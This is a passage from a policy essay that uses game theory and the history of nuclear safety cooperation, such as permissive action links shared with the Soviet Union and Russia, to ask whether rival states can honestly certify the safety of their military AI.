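| Commitment | Safety or restraint? | Does it require a report? | Who checks? |
|---|---|---|---|
| US-China nuclear statement, November 2024 | Both | No | Nobody |
| US-China agreement on AI talks, May 2026 | Talks on safety | No | Nobody |
| US-China dialogue and incident channel, September 2026 | Safety | Alerts about serious incidents, with no public threshold | Nobody |
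| Shenzhen understanding, November 2026 | Both; mostly restraint on the broad reading | No | Nobody |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Safety | "Appropriate" information, which each state chooses | Nobody |
| A Coruña declaration, February 2026 | Principles of responsible use | Not for the United States or China, which did not sign | Nobody |
| Resolution 80/58, December 2025 | Law and discussion | No | Nobody |

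Governments have agreed on more safety measures than limits, and in much more detail. The Political Declaration alone covers testing, training, oversight and shutdown. Nearly all the promises of restraint concern human control. The only clear one that the United States and China share covers the decision to use nuclear weapons, which neither seems to have wanted to leave to a machine anyway. Neither has promised the other to cap the number of its AI weapons or the capability of its military AI. The United States does try to limit China's capability, but it uses export controls on chips, which it tightened again in the week of the Shenzhen meeting.

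This fits the first two steps of the argument for certifying safety, that rivals fear each other's accidents and want each other to be careful. It doesn't test the third step, about honesty. No state yet certifies the safety or restraint of its military AI to a rival, so there are no certificates to compare with the facts.

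## Does the incentive to lie about restraint also apply to safety?

There are no real certificates to examine, but we can still reason about what a state would gain by signing a false one. With restraint, it would gain surprise. If the invented state certifies 400 drones but secretly holds 600, the extra 200 will surprise its neighbor only while the neighbor believes the certificate. A government that cheats on the ceiling therefore has to lie about it too.

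*Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes how an agreement can fail even when both states want it. A state that cannot check on its rival may assume that the rival is already building the banned weapon in secret, and start building it too to avoid falling behind.

### Why rivals ignore each other's assurances

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) examines why states go to war when both sides could avoid the losses by agreeing on a settlement beforehand. One reason it gives is that leaders know more than their rivals about their own forces and willingness to fight, and they often have reasons to misrepresent both. They may exaggerate their strength to win concessions, or hide it if revealing it would help an enemy prepare.

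Fearon then imagines that a state can announce what it would fight for, with no penalty for bluffing, before its rival decides how much to demand. If the rival demanded less after a tough announcement, every state would make one, including those that would never fight. So the rival learns nothing and demands as much as it would have anyway. In July 1914 Russia's foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. The warning was true, but Russia would have given the same one if it had been bluffing. It had little effect in Berlin, where the foreign secretary had predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg" three days earlier.

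A restraint certificate doesn't show whether a state has 400 drones or 600, because the state would certify 400 in either case. In Fearon's account, a signal is informative only if it is burdensome enough that a state with weaker forces or less resolve might not want to send it. Mobilizing an army can meet that standard, but signing a certificate is about as easy for a dishonest government as for an honest one.

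### When proof is dangerous

The obvious remedy is to let inspectors count the drones. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) asks why states seldom agree to arms control even though arming less could save them a lot of money. In its model, one state can arm in secret and another can monitor it. The monitoring has to catch cheating often enough that the first state would rather comply. But it has to reveal little enough else that the second state would rather keep the deal than use what it learns to attack or to build up its own forces. If every inspection thorough enough to catch cheating would also reveal too much, the two states cannot make a deal. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency–security trade-off.

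They use it to explain why Iraq obstructed weapons inspectors in the 1990s even after it had suspended its banned programs. Most of the obstruction concerned Saddam Hussein's palaces and the office responsible for his personal security, at a time when the United States was trying to help Iraqis overthrow him. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons. A government can therefore appear to be lying about its weapons because it is protecting a different secret.

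Between the world wars, Britain had reason to keep inspectors out because they would have revealed its shortages of war material. The Admiralty warned in 1932 that some stocks had fallen to a "dangerously low level", which Britain could accept only as long as other countries did not know. France in particular was relying on Britain's promise to defend it. The naval treaties of the period avoided this problem because spies could count battleships without inspections.

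### Does the same dilemma apply to safety data?

A safety certificate can expose weaknesses, as Britain's empty storerooms could. An enemy who read in the sample certificate that a drone flies home when it loses its radio link would conclude that jamming could send the whole force home. Full trial results would be more useful to the enemy because they would show which jammers work.

The dilemma is worse for safety than for restraint in one respect, because the neighbor wants to know how the drones behave under jamming, which is exactly what the state wants to hide. When inspectors count missiles, negotiators can sometimes protect other secrets at the site. For example, the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987 banned a class of land-based missiles. American officials devised a sensor for a missile factory that would show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without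 revealing the technical details of the permitted ones. It is hard to imagine a sensor that could do the same for the drones.

Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could inspect a state and report only whether it complies. An outside examiner could likewise report only that the drones had passed a test. But both governments would have to trust the examiner, and the neighbor would need to know how hard the test was. That information would indicate what the drones can withstand.

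AI makes any such examination more revealing. Vaynman and Volpe (2023), in *Dual Use Deception*, argue that arms control is hardest for technologies whose military and civilian uses look alike and which run through much of a state's economy and armed forces. Inspectors then need more access, and any access reveals more. If the drones share an image-recognition model with the state's missiles, an examiner who studies the drones also learns about the missiles. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe ways to check a model's test results while keeping the model itself secret. But these methods are meant for AI that uses thousands of chips for months, not for software on a drone, and engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the tools.

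The Inspectorate could share some safety information without helping an enemy much, such as how many testers it employs or that it grounded the fleet for three weeks last spring. But this is weaker evidence than test results, since a large staff can do bad work. The transparency–security trade-off therefore applies mainly to test results, which the experts' 22 practices do not ask states to publish.

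### A worked example

Secrecy explains why a state would report little about safety, but whether it would lie depends on whether it gains anything by being careless.

Suppose the invented state and its neighbor each have a drone force and must decide whether to test it carefully. The numbers here are made up, and only their relative sizes matter. Without careful testing, a state has a 10% chance of a serious accident. Careful testing reduces the state's payoff by 5 and lowers that chance to 2%, assuming commanders do not take more risks with safer drones. An accident reduces the payoff of the state that has it by 100 and its rival's by 60.

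If both states are careless, each expects to lose 10 from its own accidents (10% of 100) and 6 from its rival's (10% of 60), or 16 in all. If both are careful, each pays 5 for testing and expects to lose 2 from its own accidents and 1.2 from its rival's. That is 8.2 in all, so each is 7.8 better off than if both were careless. If only one state is careful, it is still 3 better off than if both were careless, and its rival is 4.8 better off because it benefits from the testing without paying for any.

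Each state does better by testing its systems, whatever its rival does. Depending on the rival's choice, testing raises its payoff from 4.8 to 7.8 or from 0 to 3. The hypothesis holds here because neither state wants to skip its tests, so neither has carelessness to hide. A false report also could not change the other state's behavior.

But this result doesn't depend on the harm that accidents do to rivals. Testing lowers a state's payoff by 5 and saves it 8 from its own accidents, so it would gain 3 even if those accidents never hurt anyone abroad. The 60 only determines how much each state wants the other to be careful. The case for certifying safety starts from the harm that accidents do to rivals, but the states in the example are careful because of the harm to themselves.

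Now suppose that skipping trials gives a state a military advantage because it fields new drones earlier. This raises its payoff by 6 and lowers a careful rival's payoff by 6. If both states skip trials, neither gains an advantage. If only one is careless, it now gets 10.8 and the other gets −3. This is a prisoner's dilemma: each state does better by being careless whatever the other does, but both would prefer the 7.8 they would each get if both were careful to the 0 they end up with.

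In this case, the states also have an incentive to lie about safety. If they chose only once whether to test, a false certificate would achieve nothing, because the rival would skip its tests regardless of the certificate. But neighbors face the choice every year, and each might keep testing as long as the other does. A state that secretly skipped its tests would then get 10.8 a year instead of 7.8 for as long as its rival believed its certificates. The state with 600 drones profits from certifying 400 in the same way. Brundage and colleagues expect something similar among civilian and military AI developers, who may compete by cutting corners on safety if nobody can verify their claims about it.

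The careful state may also lose more from its rival's edge than the rival gains. A state that is careful alone might lose 5, because it has to guard against weapons it cannot yet match, while its careless rival might gain only 2, because its generals don't trust untested drones enough to rely on them. The careless state then gets 6.8 and the careful one gets −2. Each state does best by testing if its rival tests (7.8 against 6.8) and by skipping the tests if its rival skips them (0 against −2). Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after a story about hunters who can catch a stag only together, but who may each settle for a hare if they doubt that the others will stay. With these payoffs, a state should test only if it thinks the chance that its rival is testing is at least two-thirds.

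| What haste does | Both careful | Careless beside a careful rival | Careful beside a careless rival | Both careless | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wins no edge | 7.8 | 4.8 | 3 | 0 | Be careful |
| Gains 6 and costs the rival 6 (prisoner's dilemma) | 7.8 | 10.8 | −3 | 0 | Be careless |
| Gains 2 and costs the rival 5 (stag hunt) | 7.8 | 6.8 | −2 | 0 | Do what the rival does |

A state gains 3 from testing for its own sake. If states would gain less than 3 by rushing and lose less than 3 by falling behind, they will be careful without any agreement. If both amounts are more than 3, they are in a prisoner's dilemma. If only the loss from falling behind is more than 3, they are in a stag hunt.

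Similar models exist for the race to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2025) argues that this race is a stag hunt. A system powerful enough to defeat every rival army could also ruin the state that lost control of it, so a state would hold back if it believed its rival was holding back too. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026), two states choose between pausing and racing, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. Depending on how the harm from a catastrophe compares with the value of winning, the model can produce any of the three games, or a one-sided case in which the leading state pauses while the one behind keeps racing. The temptation to race is greatest when the two states are nearly level.

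Both papers are about a catastrophe that would also strike the state that caused it. A drone that attacks the wrong truck is a much smaller disaster for its owner. A state therefore has less self-interested reason to be careful with most military AI than with superintelligence, and a smaller advantage is enough to tempt it to take risks.

### Why a careless state also claims to be careful

The stag hunt looks like the ideal case for safety certificates. Each state would test if it knew the other was testing, so telling each other that they are testing seems to be enough.

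In *Nash equilibria are not self-enforcing* (1990), the game theorist Robert Aumann explained why that may not work. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would gain by being the only one to change their choice. The stag hunt has two that matter here, one in which both states test and one in which neither does. Aumann argued that even if the players agree on the better one, each may learn nothing from the agreement about what the other will do.

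A state that has skipped its tests gets 6.8 if its neighbor tests and 0 if its neighbor does not. It therefore claims that its own drones are tested and safe, to get the neighbor to test. A state that has tested gets 7.8 if its neighbor tests and −2 if its neighbor does not, so it makes the same claim for the same reason. The neighbor receives the same certificate from either kind of state. As Aumann put it, in a passage quoted in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk* (Charness, 2000), the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

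A shared interest in safety does not make a state's safety claims informative, and it can even strengthen the motive to lie. A careless state that suffers more from its neighbor's accidents gains more by getting the neighbor to test, so it has more reason to pretend that it tests too.

Some economists thought Aumann was too pessimistic about how people would behave. Suppose the state has not yet decided whether to test, and expects its neighbor to believe whatever it promises. It then does best by promising to test and keeping the promise, because 7.8 is more than 6.8. Charness ran an experiment to see what people actually do, with 252 participants in Barcelona, most of them students. In each pair, one player sent a written message saying which move they intended to make, and then both players moved.

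Messages helped a great deal in the stag hunts, where players had a reason to keep their word. Senders announced the cooperative move 95% of the time, and in about nine out of ten of those cases both players made it. Without messages, both cooperated in only 13% to 21% of rounds, depending on the payoffs. Messages hardly helped in a prisoner's dilemma, where players had no such reason. Senders still promised to cooperate 79% of the time but kept only 12% of those promises.

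The order of events matters more for certificates. In another version of the stag hunt, Charness made senders choose their move before writing the message. The results were erratic and not dramatically different from those without messages. A certificate is like a message written after the move, because the drones have already passed or skipped their trials when the Inspectorate signs. The experiments therefore give more reason to trust promises to test, like those in the 2023 Political Declaration, than reports that the testing has been done.

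Even promises do not always work so well. Charness describes another experiment, by Clark and colleagues, with payoffs like Aumann's, in which both players sent messages before moving. Players announced cooperation 81% of the time but cooperated only 42% of the time, up from 19% without messages. Students playing for about $10 also had little to lose by trusting each other, whereas a government that wrongly trusted its neighbor's certificate could lose a war.

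### When a state would rather look unsafe

A state may sometimes want to understate its safety rather than overstate it, and one motive is deterrence. A government that fears a surprise attack may want its enemy to believe that retaliation would be automatic and impossible to call off. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point to the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating the decision to launch nuclear weapons, and suggest that such automation might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground. Such a state might keep a human in control but not want its rivals to know.

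A state might also lie about safety to preserve surprise. Fearon recounts that before the 1904 war between Russia and Japan, Russian leaders were almost certain they could win, while Japan's chief of staff put the chances at even. Much of the gap came from Japan's better knowledge of its own army and of Russia's weaknesses. A drone that keeps working under jamming is safer and also more useful in an attack, so a state planning an attack might report that its drones had done badly in trials.

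In the example, a state can also gain by convincing its neighbor that it will never test. Suppose that haste raises a state's payoff by 6 but lowers a careful neighbor's by only 1, perhaps because the hasty state means to use its drones against someone else. Beside a careless state, the neighbor now gets 2 by being careful and 0 by being careless too. This is the game of chicken, in which the driver who seems least likely to swerve wins. A state that convinces its neighbor that it will never test can leave all the testing to the neighbor and get 10.8.

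All these motives compete with a government's wish to look competent to its public, its allies and the buyers of its weapons, so governments probably understate safety less often than they overstate it. Still, a rival cannot correct for dishonesty just by assuming every certificate is too optimistic.

### Which game are real states playing?

Whether the incentive to lie also applies to safety depends partly on how long testing takes. Suppose having the new drones when the neighbor does not would be worth 120 in a war, and the chance of war in any year is 5%. If careful trials delay the drones by a year, skipping the trials is worth 6 (5% of 120), as in the prisoner's dilemma above. If the trials take three months, skipping them is worth only 1.5, and a state does better to test. Faster testing may therefore do more for honest reporting than declarations of shared interests.

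American policy currently treats testing as a serious cause of delay. Hegseth's January 2026 strategy memo for the Pentagon (Department of War, 2026) lists "test and evaluation and certification" among the areas where officials must remove "blockers". It sets up a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive any requirement not written into law. It also calls for the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, which leaves little time to test them against jamming and decoys.

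The strategy shows what Hegseth believes about haste. He may be wrong, but the belief is enough to create the incentive, because a government that expects to gain 6 by skipping tests will act on that expectation even if the true figure is 1. Baker and colleagues thought in 2025 that lawmakers in both the United States and China were backing away from stricter AI rules for fear of falling behind each other.

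A head start is worth more if it lasts. Rendall and colleagues cite analysts who doubt that it would, because a rival could steal the technology or find countermeasures. They also note that AI is hard to count and its abilities are hard to measure, so two governments may disagree about who is ahead, and each may think the other is overtaking it. The doubts about whether a lead would last seem strongest for software, which a spy can copy. A state that rushes might keep its lead longer if early use gave it trained operators and combat data that its rival could not steal. But an enemy may find it easier to fool a system that nobody has tested against deception, in which case the state would gain very little from rushing.

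Harm to a rival gives a state no reason of its own to be careful unless the rival would retaliate. If retaliation raised the state's loss from an accident from 100 to 200, testing would save it 16 instead of 8. After subtracting 5 for the tests, the state would be 11 ahead, and an edge of 6 would no longer tempt it. The threat of retaliation therefore favors honest safety reports about systems whose failures could start a war, such as nuclear early warning or armed drones near a tense border. It helps much less with a cyber weapon that damages a foreign hospital if nobody can trace the damage to the weapon's owner.

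All of these facts can change. If a crisis raised the chance of war during the year of trials from 5% to 50%, skipping the trials would be worth 60, far more than the state could save by preventing accidents, even with the threat of retaliation. The neighbor can work this out too, so it would have the least reason to believe a safety certificate during a crisis, when it most needs one.

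## Have nuclear rivals helped each other with weapons safety without limiting weapons?

They have, though not often. The United States has several times explained nuclear weapons safety to countries that aimed nuclear weapons at it, or might one day, without asking for a smaller arsenal in return. If rivals want each other to be careful, as the case for certifying safety assumes, these exchanges should provide evidence of it.

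### Locks and sensors

A permissive action link is a coded lock that stops anyone from using a nuclear weapon without authorization. It sits inside the weapon and interrupts a circuit that the weapon needs to arm. The crew doesn't have the code. If the president orders an attack, the code comes down the chain of command and the crew enters it to close the circuit. The first locks were little more than electromechanical combination locks. Later ones can disable the weapon after too many wrong guesses, and designers bury them so deep that a thief who tried to cut around one would probably ruin the warhead.

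An environmental sensing device guards against accidents by keeping a weapon from arming until the weapon has gone through the physical conditions of a real attack, such as the hard acceleration of a missile launch. A warhead that falls off a truck never goes through those conditions, so it stays unarmed. But the sensor would not stop a rogue crew that launched the missile properly, so a careful state wants the lock as well.

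The United States fitted the locks to its own weapons first. Papers in *NSA, Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO Memorandum No. 160* (Executive Office of the President, 1962) set out a crash program that President Kennedy's science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, drew up to put the locks on American weapons in Europe.

Locks against unauthorized use of a nuclear weapon protect both the state that owns it and its rivals. If a Soviet colonel had fired a missile at the United States without orders, Americans would have died, and the United States might have retaliated against a government that hadn't ordered the attack. A lock makes that less likely without reducing the missile's range or the size of its warhead. Judged by what a state gives up by complying, a lock is almost purely a safety measure, at least as long as the state doesn't change how it deploys the weapon.

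### Ding's comparison

The United States would have been safer if all its rivals had used good locks on their weapons, but it helped only some of them. To examine why, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares four cases in *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), using archives and 20 interviews.

Ding argues that a motive to help isn't enough. The outcome also depends on how complex the technology is and how well the two countries' experts already work together. A good engineer who hears what a simple device does can work out how to build one, but building a complex device takes know-how that engineers learn from people who have built one. Those people have to talk at length about the inside of a weapon without giving away its design, and they will do that only with colleagues they trust.

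| | Weak existing cooperation | Strong existing cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| **Simple technology** | Soviet Union, 1961–1963: shared | No case |
| **Complex technology** | China, 1990s: not shared. Pakistan, after 2001: basic help, but no advanced locks | Russia, 1994–2007: shared |

### The Soviet Union: a speech was enough

Between 1961 and 1963, American officials let the Soviet Union know about the new locks. The best-known disclosure came in December 1962, weeks after the Cuban missile crisis, when John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described them in a public speech.

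The case is useful to Ding because relations between the two countries were very bad. Their weapons scientists had almost no working contact, and they didn't need any because a speech was enough to convey the valuable information. McNaughton shared no blueprint, but he revealed that the Americans thought a lock was worth having and had found that one could work. The Soviet government did not have to reply, admit that it lacked such locks, or report whether it later installed them.

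### China: two refusals and a scandal

China had asked for help with the locks by the early 1980s. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, describes how Harold Agnew, a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, toured China's nuclear test site as a private citizen and brought the request home. The Department of Energy turned it down, saying the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty did not allow such help. Agnew thought the refusal was very shortsighted.

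The legal argument against sharing locks with China looks weak. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids its nuclear-armed members to help *non-nuclear* states acquire nuclear weapons, but a lock is not a weapon, and China counts as a nuclear-weapon state under the treaty because it tested a bomb in 1964. Officials who didn't want to help a communist rival could still use the treaty as an excuse.

Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos from 1986 to 1997, reopened the subject. In a 1994 paper for the Energy Department, he and his colleagues judged that China had built its arsenal mainly to be reliable and kept it safe through strict procedures instead of safe design. Chinese warheads did not appear to be "one-point safe", so a fire or crash that set off the explosive around the nuclear core at a single point might cause a nuclear explosion. They also did not seem to use the newer explosives that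 are hard to set off by accident. Chinese scientists said they were interested in working together on these problems.

The US government approved exchanges between American and Chinese laboratories, but the State Department at first limited them to nonproliferation and safeguarding nuclear materials. Officials from six agencies oversaw the program, and they worried about espionage and about China's links to weapons programs in Pakistan and North Korea. The laboratories could not work together on weapons safety until the permitted projects had built some trust.

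In 1999 a congressional committee led by Representative Christopher Cox accused China of stealing American warhead designs. A panel under Admiral David Jeremiah agreed that China had obtained secrets by spying, but also pointed to the possible value of scientific contacts for safety and command and control. Few in Congress paid attention. American agencies discouraged contact with the Chinese, and China ended all contact with the American weapons laboratories before the two sides had turned to cooperation on weapons safety.

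The attempt to restart the cooperation a few years later failed over the wording of a letter. General Qian Shaojun, then in charge of China's nuclear weapons research, wanted the Americans to state in writing that the earlier cooperation had been "legal and mutually beneficial". According to Hecker, the head of the US nuclear weapons agency could get the Bush administration to agree to "legal" but not to "beneficial". The Chinese insisted because the Cox report had convinced much of the Chinese public that their celebrated weapons scientists were copyists, and Qian had personally suffered as a result.

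### Pakistan: fences but no locks

After the attacks of September 11, 2001, the United States worried that terrorists or sympathetic insiders might get hold of a Pakistani weapon. It gave Pakistan about $100 million in aid, mostly for basics such as training and equipment to guard nuclear sites, but did not provide advanced locks.

Each government had doubts. Pakistan is outside the Nonproliferation Treaty and is not a nuclear-weapon state under its definition, so the legal objection that looked weak for China was much more serious for Pakistan. Pakistanis feared that an American lock might secretly let Americans disable the weapon. A fence doesn't raise that suspicion, and a country can accept one without letting foreigners near a warhead.

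### Russia: talking around the warhead

Cooperation went furthest with Russia. When the Soviet Union broke up, Russia had to bring back thousands of warheads from the other republics and dismantle many of them. *U.S.-Russian teamwork kept nuclear weapons safe*, an article by Hecker and Paul White of Los Alamos from CISAC, Stanford's security research center, explains that dismantling is the most dangerous part of a weapon's life because its explosives and metals have been corroding and reacting with each other for years. Some of the returning weapons were past their certified lifetimes. The 1986 Chernobyl disaster, which Russian weapons scientists blamed partly on Soviet isolation, had also made them eager to exchange information.

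In December 1992 Rady Ilkaev, a senior scientist at Russia's equivalent of Los Alamos, proposed direct talks on warhead safety. The US government was slow to answer, so the American laboratories began holding joint symposia with the Russians, with the State Department's permission but no formal treaty. By the end of September 1993 they had 40 small projects under way, according to David Nokes of Sandia National Laboratories in *A Roundtable Discussion on the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange Agreement* (Hecker, 2023). Official negotiations began in February 1994, and the two sides finished a text in only three rounds.

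The U.S. and Russian governments signed the Warhead Safety and Security Exchange in December 1994. Their agreement, *Exchange of Technical Information in the Field of Nuclear Warhead Safety* (1994), covers dismantlement, the protection of warheads "through external means", and what each country could safely publish about warhead design. It does not limit any weapons, nor does it require either country to report how safe its own weapons are or show that it has used anything it learned. A joint steering committee approved the program by consensus, and either country could leave on six months' notice.

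The scientists could exchange only unclassified information about nuclear warheads, but they found several ways to work around this limit.

The two sides worked on equipment that surrounds the warhead, such as containers that survive a crash, armored blankets that stop bullets and railcars that signal tampering. These make a warhead safer, and engineers can discuss them without revealing much about what is inside. The two sides also discussed methods. The American participants explained that an ordinary industrial solvent could loosen explosives stuck to metal parts, which were usually removed mechanically. One Russian called this a gift. The technique reveals almost nothing about the shape of either country's bombs. When Arkady Brish, a veteran Russian weapons designer, lectured at Sandia, the Russian minister told him to explain the broad approaches and leave out the details.

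In 1988, when the United States and the Soviet Union measured each other's nuclear tests, Soviet scientists worried that the American cables might pick up an electrical pulse containing sensitive information. At first they could not explain the worry without disclosing what they wanted to protect. Evgeny Avrorin, a leading Russian weapons scientist, recalls in Hecker's roundtable that the two sides eventually agreed to filter out the high-frequency part of the pulse, which nobody needed to measure the size of the explosion. Avrorin thought the trust gained from those tests shaped everything that followed.

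The participants completed more than 100 joint projects, by CISAC's count. They also involved the fire departments of Los Alamos and Sarov, its Russian counterpart, because wildfires threatened both. Ding dates the end of the exchange to 2007, while CISAC says the governments failed to extend the agreement in 2005. CISAC blames both governments, saying that Washington added legal conditions and turned its attention from safety to arms control and transparency, while Moscow grew less willing to have American technicians at its nuclear sites.

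### Did the help make anyone safer?

People who opposed sharing the locks had three main objections.

The simplest objection was that help may reward proliferation. If a country that builds a bomb in defiance of the treaty then receives American safety technology, the next country may expect the same, and its scientists will have one less problem to solve. This objection was strongest for Pakistan and weakest for the Soviet Union, which already had a large arsenal when McNaughton spoke.

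The political scientist Peter Feaver warned that safer weapons may encourage riskier deployment. A government without locks may store its warheads under guard, apart from their missiles, because it does not trust every officer who might otherwise hold one. Good locks would let it hand out assembled weapons. This is risk compensation, which means taking greater risks because a safety measure has made each one smaller. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) reports that American policymakers feared this would happen in Pakistan and saw that as a reason to withhold the locks.

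Locks could do harm if they persuade a state to deploy warheads it would otherwise keep in storage. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the yearly chance of unauthorized use is 1 in 1,000 if a state stores its warheads separately, 1 in 100 if it deploys them assembled and unlocked, and 1 in 500 if it deploys them assembled and locked. Adding locks to weapons that are already deployed would cut the risk to a fifth. But if the locks persuade the state to take its warheads out of storage, the risk doubles, and its rivals also face a force that can fire at shorter notice.

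Feaver's objection depends on how the state would have deployed its weapons without help. The American locks went on weapons that were already in Europe, so they improved safety with almost no downside. Pakistan was still deciding how to deploy its arsenal, and help could have influenced that decision. The objection is therefore a good reason to examine a rival's posture before helping it, but not to refuse help to a rival whose missiles are already on alert.

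The last objection was about secrets. A donor that explains its locks may teach someone to defeat them, and a recipient may worry that a donated lock has a back door. Sharing ideas instead of hardware eases both fears, since the recipient builds its own device and the donor never sees it. But this works best for simple technology, and the donor doesn't know what the recipient built.

### Trust, politics or law?

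There is good evidence for Ding's explanation. The United States had a motive to help in all four cases, so motive alone cannot explain why the outcomes differed. Good political relations cannot explain it either, since the 1962 disclosures happened without them. The Russian record also shows that trust helped. Scientists who had met at the test sites in 1988 and over shipping containers in 1992 had a draft agreement ready when their governments finally asked for one.

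Trust between scientists is a harder explanation to apply to the Chinese case. Ties between the weapons scientists were weaker than in the Russian case, but not negligible. Los Alamos scientists visited China's test site in 1990 and its main weapons laboratory in 1994, and Hecker describes the access as extraordinary. But the scientists lacked permission to work together on safety. The State Department kept safety off the agenda before the Cox report, and afterward the two governments could not agree on a single adjective. Stronger ties might have survived the scandal, but ties are strong partly because governments allow scientists to meet, so trust may be as much a result of politics as an alternative explanation.

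Russia in the 1990s was also unusual in ways that have little to do with trust. It was short of money, and the Americans were paying. Yuri Barmakov, who directed a Russian weapons institute, admits in Hecker's roundtable that the first motives were curiosity and "materialistic interest", and that even modest contracts were a great help. Congress had a reason to spend that it never had with China, because it feared Soviet warheads would be lost or stolen. Most of the people who describe the exchange took part in it, so they would naturally credit the scientists and blame the officials.

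Four cases are too few to separate all these influences, particularly when the same country was the donor every time. A Russian or Chinese donor might weigh the risks differently. The standard for success also varies, since a public speech counts as sharing in one case and a decade of joint projects in another. The safest conclusion is that trust between experts helps a great deal with sharing complicated technology once both governments have decided to permit it, but probably can't replace that decision.

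### Sharing is not certifying

Nobody signed anything like a safety certificate in any of the four cases, which is the important fact for the question of honest reporting. The Americans explained how to make weapons safer, but they did not receive, and mostly did not ask for, a statement that the other side had done so.

Some evidence suggests that Russia used what it learned. According to CISAC, one Russian expert said the exchanges led to new federal regulations on weapons safety and emergency response. *Epilogue* (Hecker, 2023) points out that the disasters the West feared in the Russian nuclear complex, including a serious nuclear accident or a stolen weapon, did not happen. But regulations may go unenforced, and accidents with nuclear weapons are rare enough that a good record over 25 years could be partly luck.

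Outsiders still disagree about whether China's weapons have such locks. Hecker and colleagues guessed in 1994 that Russia might have helped China with them. But Hecker's review of Russian publications on the long cooperation between the two countries' weapons laboratories found much work on weapons-related science and hardly any on safety or security. Hecker is a former director of Los Alamos who has visited China some 40 times, and he can't settle the matter, so a one-line certificate from Beijing would not settle it for most Americans either.

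The Chinese case also shows that calling tests a safety measure can leave out the purpose a rival would most want to know about. During Hecker's visit in October 1994, Chinese scientists said they needed a few more nuclear tests before a test ban, to make their weapons safer. That same week, without telling their guests, they carried out a test in the western desert. The Harvard researcher Hui Zhang, whose history of the program Hecker relies on, concludes that this test demonstrated principles for a new generation of warheads, which later allowed China to put several on one missile. The scientists' explanation was still partly true. China said that a test in July 1996 had proved a design with the safer explosives.

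The Russians were much more candid. They told recent enemies that some of their warheads were overdue for dismantling and that problems might slow the work. At a planning meeting in 1993, one asked White what to do when "you can no longer count on people" to obey the rules. A government would hardly publish an admission like that, but the Russians made it in a closed meeting, to specialists who had similar problems and could offer help. The later agreement let either country mark what it shared as sensitive and forbid the other to pass it on. This supports the hypothesis that rivals can be honest about safety, but a certificate sent to every foreign ministry would not meet these conditions.

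### What remains of the contacts in 2026

Nearly all nuclear cooperation between the United States and Russia has ended, and New START, the last treaty limiting their long-range warheads, expired in 2026. In the Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Nuclear Weapons*, an archive of the laboratory exchanges, Nokes and White lament that many of the people who built the relationships have retired or died, and that younger experts have no similar place to meet. If Ding is right about trust, the two countries would need years to rebuild it before they could discuss anything complicated.

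Hecker writes that technical cooperation between the United States and China on nuclear matters is "essentially nonexistent". Unofficial contacts have lasted longer than official ones. *Technical Cooperation on Nuclear Risk Reduction with China* (Brandt and Hecker, 2023) describes a Stanford program that worked with Chinese nuclear experts from 2014 to 2020, with security against terrorism among its main topics. In July 2026, experts from both countries met for two days at a nuclear security center near Beijing that their governments had opened together ten years earlier. NTI (2026), the American nonprofit that helped organize the meeting, writes that strategic competition has "derailed" official engagement on the subject. The talks covered the protection of nuclear materials and facilities, including the use of AI to detect intruders, but not the safety of warheads.

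### A permissive action link for AI?

The locks are an attractive model for military AI because one rival could give them to another, making both safer without taking away either's weapons. How well the model fits depends on which part of an AI weapon would be locked.

It fits the invented state's drones fairly well. Engineers could put a separate circuit between the drone's computer and its warhead, and keep it open until the drone receives a coded authorization from headquarters. If a battery commander sent the drones across a border against orders, they would fly unarmed. A second device could keep the warhead from arming until the drone had flown some distance from its launcher. The state could publish both designs without showing its neighbor how to make drones recognize trucks.

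But neither device would stop an authorized drone from mistaking a bus for a truck. A nuclear lock controls whether someone can use a weapon, while most concerns about AI are about what the system does after an authorized person switches it on. An AI agent that carries out cyberattacks would be even harder to lock, because it has no warhead, only the ability to run commands on a computer. Programmers could make it require a code to start, but anyone who obtained the software and removed that check would have a copy that worked just as well.

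Much of AI safety also depends on how developers train and examine the model, and those techniques are hard to share safely. RAND notes that a test of whether a model can help with cyberattacks could also be used to train it to carry them out. Scientists study how models work internally largely to make them safer, but this research has occasionally led to more efficient designs. Unlike explaining a combination lock to the Soviet Union, which would not have improved its missiles, explaining these methods to China might improve its AI.

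Software would also make it harder to know whether a rival had kept its locks. Removing a lock from a nuclear warhead means opening the warhead, but if a drone's authorization check existed only in code, a programmer could delete it from the whole fleet in an afternoon. A certificate could therefore become false within a day of the Inspectorate signing it.

RAND therefore considers it safer for the United States to talk to China about managing risks and reporting incidents than about technical methods. Such talks could still encourage riskier deployment, but they would put fewer secrets at risk. The United States might also learn from China about incident reporting, since all three Chinese AI regulations in force when RAND wrote, in January 2025, required some form of it.

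## How candid are national reports under the Convention on Nuclear Safety?

American and Russian weapons scientists swapped advice on warhead safety for years without certifying anything to each other. The clearest working example of governments formally reporting on safety alone is the Convention on Nuclear Safety, which covers nuclear power plants. Every three years, each member sends the others a written report and then answers their questions.

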